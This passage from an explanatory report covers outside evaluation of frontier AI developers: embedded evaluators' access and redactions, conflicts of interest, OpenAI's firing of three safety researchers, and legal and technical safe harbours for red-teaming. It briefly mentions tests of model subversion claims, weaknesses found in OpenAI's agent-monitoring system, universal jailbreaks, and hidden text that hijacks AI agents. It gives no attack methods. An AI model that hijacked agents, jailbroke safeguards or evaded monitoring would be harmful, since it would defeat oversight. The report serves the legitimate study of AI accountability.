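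OpenAI approves the Transluce employees who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It provides devices, temporary desks and computing power, but does not pay Transluce. Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. For those models, the public will have to rely on the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings.

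The committee is also the last stage of the dispute procedure. Transluce first takes a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate it to executives and the committee. If that doesn't resolve it, Transluce can approach the committee directly. Transluce calls the committee independent, but it belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI, so nobody outside the organisation makes the final decision.

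Six weeks contain 30 weekdays, less any holidays around the new year, which is more than the 20 business days that the AEF-1 standard suggests evaluators often need. After the pilot, Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader and deeper access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. According to Infobae, Transluce also plans to study how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

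#### Goodfire

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will use its own software to monitor training runs and help find the causes of unwanted behaviour. This appears to be white-box access to a closed model. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had used such access.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn. Goodfire probably sees more of the models' internals than any other assessor, but its work has the least to do with public accountability. It could still make OpenAI's models safer, because OpenAI's engineers can act on the findings directly.

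### How the terms compare

The table leaves out Goodfire because its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers. "Not reported" marks terms that don't appear in the accounts by Reuters, NPR, Infobae or Mother Jones, or in Transluce's description of its own pilot.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Not reported | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks |
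| **Systems** | Roughly those that Anthropic's risk-assessment teams use | Agreed models and checkpoints, with related code, data and records | Checkpoints, task records and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| **Staff contact** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Approved employees; others only with OpenAI's involvement | Not reported | Only researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
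| **Choice of questions** | METR assesses risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about subversion, with questions agreed beforehand | METR sets priorities within the run | Quality of OpenAI's post-training alignment tests |
| **Right to publish** | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | Independent conclusions; OpenAI can redact supporting evidence | Not reported | Own text, subject to redactions; no results on internal-only models |
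| **Developer's power to narrow access** | Three categories of information closed from the start | Can withhold for security, intellectual property or technical reasons | Access within agreed limits | Decides on every request for more |
| **Developer's power to end access** | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

METR's team at Anthropic has the practical advantage that it can follow a lead from one kind of evidence to another. If a model does something odd in a test, the team may be able to look for similar incidents in internal records and then ask an engineer about them. OpenAI has divided this work among several organisations, so if Transluce suspected that a weak test had let through a fault from an earlier stage of training, it might have to request the training records even if METR or Apollo Research already had them.

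The arrangements also differ in how well the developer can predict what evaluators will check. OpenAI knows which claims Apollo Research will test and which models and periods it will examine. Anthropic knows less about where METR will look, because a resident team with broad access can choose as it goes. METR's work at OpenAI falls between the two, since OpenAI knows which training run METR will examine but not what it will look for.

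The durations in the OpenAI agreements may make them easier for an evaluator to plan around. Apollo Research can design a four-month study and Transluce a six-week one. This advantage holds only if OpenAI cannot end the work early, and it is unclear from the published terms whether it can.

### Does OpenAI's programme keep Altman's promise?

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. This is strong evidence that OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's pledge, because Transluce knows what access it has and has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI before a larger assessment in 2027.

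Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which may reveal doubts that never reach a formal document. Von Arx values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots".

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that the company has the final say on much of the investigation and sets different terms for each assessor. Terms can reasonably differ, since a study of training incentives needs different records from a study of safety tests, but the differences make it harder for the public to judge how much any one assessor could have found. The magazine also criticises OpenAI for approving the members of some research teams. Some screening is hard to avoid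 when outsiders will handle valuable secrets, but a developer could use it to exclude a critic. Anthropic has a similar problem because it chooses its evaluators.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi blog, welcomes the programme, the choice of evaluators and the questions they will investigate, but agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its promises under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge. He takes this as a sign that the company may be retreating from that pledge, though he hopes the pilot will be a step towards it.

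OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen these relationships over time and wants to share what it learns so the industry can develop good practice. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they hear informally.

This reply has some merit. Both sides are trying these arrangements for the first time, and a company that starts with limited access can extend it once the security rules have proved workable. But OpenAI could have followed the detailed proposals METR published in October, or the example of Anthropic, which had already given METR broader access than any of OpenAI's assessors appears to have. Altman had also promised employee-like access in September, despite the lack of standards.

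Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work for its most advanced models, defended the programme on different grounds, saying that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, those that matter most for assessing important safety claims. If the claims are well chosen, an evaluator may need little else to test them. For example, a researcher investigating whether training rewarded deception can learn a lot from the training data, the reward records and a series of checkpoints, and may not need the company's other files.

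The disagreement is therefore partly about what embedded evaluators are for. Access limited to a set of claims may be enough to show that one of them is wrong, but it is much less suited to finding a danger that neither the company nor the evaluator thought to include. ITPro quotes OpenAI as hoping that its assessors will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Broader access would serve that purpose best.

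### Access at other developers

Google and Meta gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for the pilot in early 2026. xAI, which develops the Grok models, has also given METR access and free use of its models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia all promised independent evaluations by signing the White House Accord.

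A signature alone does not settle whether an evaluator will work on site for a year or have an account for a week. METR tentatively plans a process like its pilot for late 2026. Google and Meta would then have to decide whether to give it access to their internal models again.

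## Can evaluators report freely when the developer controls their access?

When Google and Meta decide whether to give METR access again, they can consider what it wrote about them last time. Any evaluator that needs a developer's consent for the next engagement has a reason to soften its criticism in this one. Suppose an evaluator values continued access to a company at $5m, counting the research it can do there and the grants that research attracts. If a blunt report makes the company 10 percentage points more likely to end the relationship, the expected cost of writing one is $0.5m. The evaluator will write bluntly only if informing the public and keeping its reputation are worth more to it than that.

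Even when the developer makes no threats, an evaluator can feel pressure to protect its access. It can do so without lying, by choosing a narrower question, calling a failure an area for improvement, or agreeing to publish later. The pressure also grows as the access improves. If a desk inside the company is worth $20m to the evaluator, the same 10-point risk of losing it has an expected cost of $2m. A contract that guaranteed access for two years regardless of what the evaluator published would remove most of this pressure at first, but the pressure would return as the renewal date approached.

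A developer can influence what the public learns from an evaluation by choosing the evaluator, controlling publication, paying for the work, and deciding which employees the evaluator may talk to.

### Choosing the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and experts consider this a threat to independence, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. A developer that chooses reviewers likely to favor it has little need to pressure them later. Suppose one group of researchers thinks reading a model's written reasoning is an adequate safeguard, and another group doubts it. Both may report honestly, but the developer can get a friendlier report by hiring the first.

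Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with the right expertise have probably come into contact with the companies before. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. It recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills a project needs against potential bias.

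An independent body could choose the evaluators instead, but it would have to pick from the same small group. The personal ties would remain, though evaluators would have less to gain from being agreeable.

### Redaction before November 2026

In the talks over publication rights that Reuters reported in October, Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about trade secrets. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, competitors would be interested in how quickly a company's training methods are improving, but an evaluator also needs those figures to estimate how soon more dangerous models will arrive.

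Earlier redactions seem to have done little harm. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed from its 2025 report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said the removals did not affect METR's conclusions.

In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) discussed the passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, which gave readers a second opinion on text they could not see. Reviewing the cuts doesn't help with evidence that the developer never put in its report. In its May review, METR noted that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on unpublished tests, monitoring and a staff survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

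Developers can also get to edit what evaluators write. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic had an opportunity to review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text.

### METR's November assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The speedup matters for safety because faster improvement in models leaves less time to prepare for the next one. METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

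Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of what it saw. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the efficiency of its training methods, staff numbers, internal surveys and documents on research AI had done by itself. METR held about 15 interviews with key staff, on a wide but predefined range of topics that excluded the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers met METR frequently, collected data for it and commented on its analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive.

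In return, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table appears in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report.

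METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

Readers can see some of the evidence for the first conclusion. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many test results. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, so outsiders without METR's access could not have calculated it.

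Readers can check much less of another conclusion, that METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, so they depend heavily on METR's judgement. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles. METR was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times as more detailed information came in.

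METR acknowledged that the public has to trust it more than is ideal. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit the evidence together. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, but other specialists could have offered their own interpretations and might have found that METR was too alarmed. Redaction makes an evaluator's mistakes harder to catch, whether or not they favour the developer.

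### Anthropic's reasons for redacting

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He accepted that Anthropic's many redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic made them because the material was commercially sensitive and because revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice, but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

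The second reason is somewhat persuasive, because a method that speeds up research at one company would probably work at another. But a developer could give the same reason for removing something embarrassing, and readers couldn't tell. METR's freedom to publish its conclusions provides some protection, since Anthropic could hide the evidence for a conclusion but not the conclusion itself. Anthropic could also show the full report to someone without making it public. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting any report at all, but wants Congress to demand the full version.

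We can infer little from the assessment about how Anthropic will apply the terms it announced in October for its embedded evaluators. McCandlish said the work began well before that scheme and was separate from it. The October terms reportedly allow only three narrow kinds of redaction. Anthropic would have to interpret one of them, model architecture, very broadly to remove figures on staffing or training efficiency from a report by the embedded team.

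METR's *Updates* lists a second document from 5 November, a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. In that review, METR examined an argument Anthropic wrote, while in the acceleration assessment it aimed to answer the question itself from internal data. METR's statement about losing most of its best evidence applies only to the acceleration assessment.

### Who pays

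METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for its risk assessments. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71m in commitments in six months. METR says it does accept access and free use of models from the companies it assesses. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, it said that this free use and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies." Although donations free METR from needing developers' money, much of the work they fund still requires developers' models.

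Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and NPR describes the relationship as promoting Anthropic's tools to businesses. A damaging report from Accenture could therefore put off the customers it is helping Anthropic sell to.

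A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. That rule would exclude Accenture's current arrangement with Anthropic, if their partnership counts as significant, but developers could still pay for the evaluation itself. When NPR asked about the conflict of interest, Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which do not address it. Anthropic did not respond to NPR, but it has acknowledged that the industry has not settled its standards for evaluators' funding, access and reporting.

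Anthropic's criteria for evaluators seem stricter than its practice. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that, under the criteria, evaluators should be independent of the developer, for example by owning no shares in it and receiving no funding from it. Accenture would fail that test unless Anthropic exempts evaluation fees.

Accenture has many other clients and would survive the loss of an evaluation contract more easily than a small nonprofit, so the fee alone may give Anthropic little influence over it. The sales partnership is the more serious problem, because Accenture would still want it to prosper even if a central fund like the one in the Gujarat trial paid the fee.

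A developer may also want to buy its evaluator. thezvi relays a report that Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, turned down OpenAI's interest in acquiring it. This suggests Goodfire values its independence, but any evaluator that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to impress that company.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators can rarely understand a developer's documents without explanation, so they depend on employees who are willing to talk. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that OpenAI said on 1 October 2026 it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. They were Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, and Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on alignment.

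The *Wall Street Journal*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI alleged the three fired researchers had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, adds that OpenAI said the misconduct went further. On 9 October its research leaders said that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in an open letter. In their note, reproduced in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that it was forgiving of mistakes made in good faith, and that many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations. They declined to give details because the company generally keeps employment matters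 private.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. He replied that "talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

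Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter stated that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang said the dismissals showed remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that all three denied being the source of a September news story about security concerns at OpenAI.

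The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. The only detailed public account comes from the people the company dismissed. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may have good reasons not to discuss the evidence. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the reports did not identify the allegedly leaked information or the outside group, and that the *Wall Street Journal* did not connect the dismissals to the Hugging Face investigation.

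The dismissals could make staff more cautious even if OpenAI was justified. An employee who knows only the public statements can't tell which conversations with an evaluator would break the rules, so she may answer questions briefly and volunteer nothing.

Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so it didn't end the relationship.

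### How the attestation rule affects conversations

OpenAI's attestation rule requires Apollo Research to have independent evidence or the company's formal confirmation before it publishes what OpenAI staff say. The rule has a sensible purpose. An engineer may misremember or know only part of the story, and a company can reasonably object to a public report presenting a casual remark as established fact. An attestation is also better evidence than an anonymous quotation, because OpenAI would be publicly responsible if it were false.

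But a request for an attestation can expose the person who spoke. If Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm that a monitoring system failed for two weeks, and only two of the employees Apollo has interviewed work on monitoring, OpenAI can easily guess where the information came from. Apollo could look for the failure in the records first, or hide the question in a longer list, though neither would certainly protect the employee. After the October dismissals, staff might reasonably worry about this even if OpenAI never intends to punish anyone.

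The rule also works poorly for opinions. Suppose three engineers privately tell Apollo that they don't trust the monitoring system. The logs probably wouldn't show this, and OpenAI may be unwilling to confirm that its staff have doubts. Apollo could use what the engineers said to decide which tests to run, but if those tests found nothing, readers might never learn of the concern. Private interviews, which METR has asked all developers to allow, would make it easier for staff to share such doubts, but evaluators would also need permission to publish what they heard without naming anyone.

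### Do dependent evaluators publish bad news?

METR has published several findings critical of the developers that gave it access. In May it criticised the survey of model use in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, question wording and framing, and concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it. Three months later Anthropic gave METR access for the acceleration assessment, and in October it gave METR the broadest access of any outside evaluator.

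OpenAI also continued to work with METR after public criticism. On 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate on the Hugging Face attack and the wider risks from AI agents. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The new agreement followed less than four weeks later.

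These cases count against the simplest form of the worry, that an evaluator loses access after a critical report, but they don't rule out milder effects. A developer may want a list of security weaknesses because it can fix them. When METR made its criticism in May, it also agreed that the risk was very low.

The acceleration assessment is harder to classify, because its conclusion was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for slower progress, but investors might have welcomed it shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut. Infobae reports that employees had estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, and that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Ajeya Cotra of METR also said publicly that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. An evaluator worried about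 losing access would probably have let the company announce that itself.

But METR may be unusual. It has donors, works with several developers and is well enough known that a company could not quietly drop it. A smaller evaluator that depends on one developer has more to lose and may be easier to replace. Smaller groups do sometimes complain. SecureBio publicly disclosed that its test at OpenAI had been shortened, though it had still accepted the short deadline.

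Softened reports are also hard to detect, because nobody sees what the evaluator would have written if it had nothing to lose. METR's reports on models from developers it doesn't work with might offer a comparison. METR lists 15 evaluations of particular models, and three of them, all of Chinese models, involved no cooperation from the company. If METR described similar results noticeably more harshly in those three, that would suggest it softens its reports on partners' models. But three reports are very few, and METR had much less information about those models, so a difference in tone could have other causes.

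The best-documented restrictions so far are on how evaluators can use evidence. Anthropic let METR state its conclusions but removed most of the strongest evidence for them, and OpenAI lets Apollo talk to staff but limits how it can use what they say. METR can still persuade many readers because they know its earlier work. Readers would be much less likely to believe a new evaluator that reported the same conclusion with the same gaps.

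## How can researchers without a contract test a model?

An independent red-teamer can publish what she likes because she has no agreement with the developer and no privileged access to lose. But she needs an account, and developers' terms of service usually forbid the tests she wants to run.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies. It found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others banned bypassing a model's safeguards and did not make clear when research was exempt. A company could respond to a breach by closing the account or suing. Only three of the seven seemed to have an appeals process.

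Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. They do describe the case of an artist who published evidence that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation.

Companies don't always enforce these rules, and Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI as often lax. But a researcher who needs the same account for her other work may not want to take the risk. Some researchers choose milder tests, or share their most sensitive findings only with close contacts. These observations come from people who went ahead with such research, so they can't show how many others gave up.

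### How a study can fall apart

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model refuses requests for poison recipes as reliably in Welsh or Zulu as in English. She plans to send 300 requests in each of ten languages. If the model refuses all 300 in a language, she can estimate that its failure rate in that language is below about 1%. She will report any failures to the developer, wait for a fix, and then send all 3,000 requests again. This example uses invented figures to illustrate real problems.

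A researcher who tries to get poison recipes from a model breaks the developer's terms of service, and her university's lawyers may tell her not to try. She could ask for rude jokes instead, but that would measure something much less important.

Rate limits, which cap how many queries an account can send in a given time, could slow her down next. At 100 queries a day, the first round would take 30 days. Cost is a minor problem for this study, since both rounds come to $120 at two cents a query. If she were testing an AI agent on long tasks at $10 a run, the same 6,000 trials would cost $60,000.

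Suppose the developer's monitoring flags her account after 1,200 queries and the company suspends it. If she has tested one language at a time, she has complete results for four languages and none for the other six. If she has shuffled the languages, she has about 120 results for each. Even if the model refused every request, she could only conclude that the failure rate in each language is below about 2.5%. She could open a second account, but to the company that would look like evading a ban.

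Even if a researcher keeps her account, the developer may update the model or its filters partway through her tests. If she tested five languages before the update and five after it, she can't tell whether a difference comes from the language or the update. Running the prompts for all ten languages in random order prevents this confusion, but her failure rates then combine results from two systems. Some APIs let users request a dated version of a model, though the developer may still change the filters around it.

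The developer may also retire the model before the second round. If the new model does better, she can't tell whether the company fixed the flaw she reported or just trained a different model. No one else can repeat the first round to check her work, either. As a partial remedy, Anthropic lets researchers apply to use certain retired models in special cases, at the normal price, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program*.

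A model with downloadable weights avoids most of these problems, because a researcher can keep her own copy and query it without an account. Longpre and colleagues give this as a reason so much red-teaming used Meta's Llama 2. But results from an open model may not hold for the closed models that most people use.

### A legal promise and a technical one

Longpre and his 22 co-authors, from MIT, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere, asked AI companies to make two promises to researchers who act in good faith.

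The first is a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue. The company would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and would not bring a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted material. It would also waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

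The second is a technical safe harbour, which protects the researcher's account. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for research, and could not restrict a study because its results might hurt the business. It would offer an access programme with independent review of applications and a transparent appeals process, and would reinstate researchers it had wrongly suspended. A researcher in the poison study needs this promise more than the first, because even if the company never sues her, it can end her work by closing her account.

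In return, researchers would test only systems the company had opened to testing, avoid other people's data, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Neither promise protects anyone from prosecution. Generating some images is a crime whatever the purpose, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that governments provide their own safe harbours for red-teaming that involves illegal content. In June 2024, three of them made the wider case for safe harbours to the US government. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

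### What companies have adopted

OpenAI read a draft of the proposal in January 2024 and, before it was public, extended its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours for security research only, and each kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. Google had a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, but no safe harbour.

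Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) stated that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. The brief draws on the same 2024 study, so it is weak evidence that nothing had changed since then.

In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and a larger group also called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. Sharing matters because a trick that works on one model often works on others. At present, researchers have to pass on the reports themselves. Anthropic, for example, asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in several companies' services to report it to each company separately.

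HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, cites the 2025 proposal as one basis for the AI Research Safe Harbor it launched in January 2026. According to HackerOne (2026), an organisation that adopts the safe harbor agrees not to sue good-faith researchers, to exempt them from some restrictive terms, and to support them if a third party makes a claim. The protection covers only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls. The announcement does not mention keeping accounts open or hearing appeals, so the safe harbor mainly provides the legal promise. It also does not create the shared reporting system.

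HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* improves on older company policies because a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and it can't withdraw protection after the research is done. But adoption is voluntary and does not change which systems researchers may test, so a developer could display the badge while keeping its main model off limits.

Uptake of HackerOne's older safe harbour, which covers ordinary security research, gives some idea of how quickly companies may adopt the new one. HackerOne introduced the older one in 2022, and in May 2026 171 of 590 HackerOne programmes (about 29%) had it, according to pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026). The company behind the audit makes AI security-testing software and has not published its data.

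Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but that doesn't mean it has adopted the AI safe harbour. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control over outside research. Neither company responded to CyberScoop's questions.

### Disclosure policies, programmes and bounties

A vulnerability disclosure policy sets out what outsiders may test, how to report a flaw and when they may publish it. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), a 2023 version of OpenAI's policy, and the rules that Longpre and colleagues quote from Cohere, a developer of language models for businesses. OpenAI has changed its rules since 2023, and on its newer disclosure page it refers researchers to its bug bounty for detailed guidelines.

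| | Anthropic (February 2025) | OpenAI (2023) | Cohere (early 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Websites, apps and other internet-facing systems; excludes red-teaming of models | Internet-facing systems and cloud servers | Stress tests and attacks on the model through the API |
| **Secrecy** | Until Anthropic gives written notice | Until OpenAI authorises release, which it aims to do within 90 days | Researchers may use harmful outputs only to document the attack responsibly |
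| **Response time** | Acknowledges a report within three business days | Up to ten business days to confirm a report | No deadline in its note on testing |

Cohere's short note suits the poison study best, because it openly permits attacks on the model. Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. But its policy excludes red-teaming, so a researcher who sends such an email can't count on the policy's safe harbour. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but it sets no deadline for giving permission. A researcher can more easily plan a paper around OpenAI's 90-day target, though the target is not a guarantee.

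Researcher access programmes mainly reduce the cost of testing. Anthropic gives free API credits for its standard models to people working on safety topics it considers a high priority. The credits don't exempt researchers from its rules, and Anthropic says this explicitly about its usage policy in a similar programme for scientists. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* says researchers must choose between waiting for programmes that don't reply and risking their accounts.

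Bug bounties authorise attacks, but only on what the company wants to know about. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty that covers, for example, hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. It pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. It excludes ordinary jailbreaks. OpenAI runs a private programme for jailbreaks that could help someone cause biological harm, which pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the programme's whole set of test questions.

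Anthropic also concentrates on universal jailbreaks. Its earlier programme was open only to people it invited (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a continuing scheme on HackerOne to find universal jailbreaks and check whether the company's monitoring detects them. Anyone can also use the form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) to report a universal jailbreak that elicits information on biological threats.

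None of these bounties is well suited to the poison study. A model that complies 2% of the time when asked in Welsh has a serious weakness, but the researcher has not found a universal jailbreak. A bounty also pays nothing for evidence that safeguards work, so the public can't learn a model's failure rate from the bounties a company has paid. The company chooses which model researchers can test, too. OpenAI ended testing of GPT-5.5 in its biology programme on 27 July 2026 and moved the programme to GPT-5.6, though it announced the date beforehand so participants could plan for it.

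A researcher who loses her account can appeal, but Anthropic grants few appeals. It received about 52,000 from banned users in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, or roughly 3%. Most of those users may have deserved their bans, and the figures don't show how many were researchers.

### How social-media researchers lost access

Academics who study social media once collected posts through free or cheap APIs, much as red-teamers now use the APIs of AI companies. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) traces how academics' access shrank at X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta between 2018 and 2024.

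In 2021 Twitter, now X, opened an academic track that let researchers collect ten million posts a month. The company closed it in 2023 and sent researchers to its paid service, where one million posts a month cost $5,000. Many projects ended, including Botometer, a tool for detecting automated accounts. Reddit began charging $0.24 per 1,000 API calls in 2023, or $12,000 for a project that makes 50 million calls a year. Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which researchers used to track how posts spread, in August 2024. Meta offers a free replacement, but only to people at approved kinds of institution.

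A company can therefore end a line of research through its prices, without banning anyone. More than 100 researchers also gave up studying X because they worried that Elon Musk would sue them, according to a 2023 report cited by Longpre and colleagues.

Burnat and Davidson argue that platforms closed access as they came to rely more on AI. They match each restriction with an AI launch by the same company within six months of it. This is weak evidence of a connection, because large platforms launch AI features often. The order is also wrong in at least one pair, since X ended free access in February 2023 and released its Grok assistant in November. Money is a simpler explanation for some of the restrictions. Reddit, for example, sells its data to AI companies such as OpenAI.

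The European Union has tried to restore access by law. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers obtain data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, in order to study risks such as the spread of illegal content. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. A national regulator then requests the data from the platform, so the researcher doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

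The right did not quickly give researchers access. In late 2024, Burnat and Davidson scored 19 large services against their own reading of Article 40. Social-media platforms averaged 32%, and no service reached 100%, which meant full compliance. The scores may be too harsh, because Burnat and Davidson gave a service zero on any point where its documents were missing or unclear. But they also found specific failures, including that no platform gave access to data on how algorithms amplify posts.

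### Would permission to probe shelter abusers?

The platforms had reason to be careful. An academic's personality quiz had used Facebook's API to collect data on millions of people, and that data ended up with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Burnat and Davidson accept that fear of misuse "has merit", but point out that platforms gave commercial partners far more data than they gave universities.

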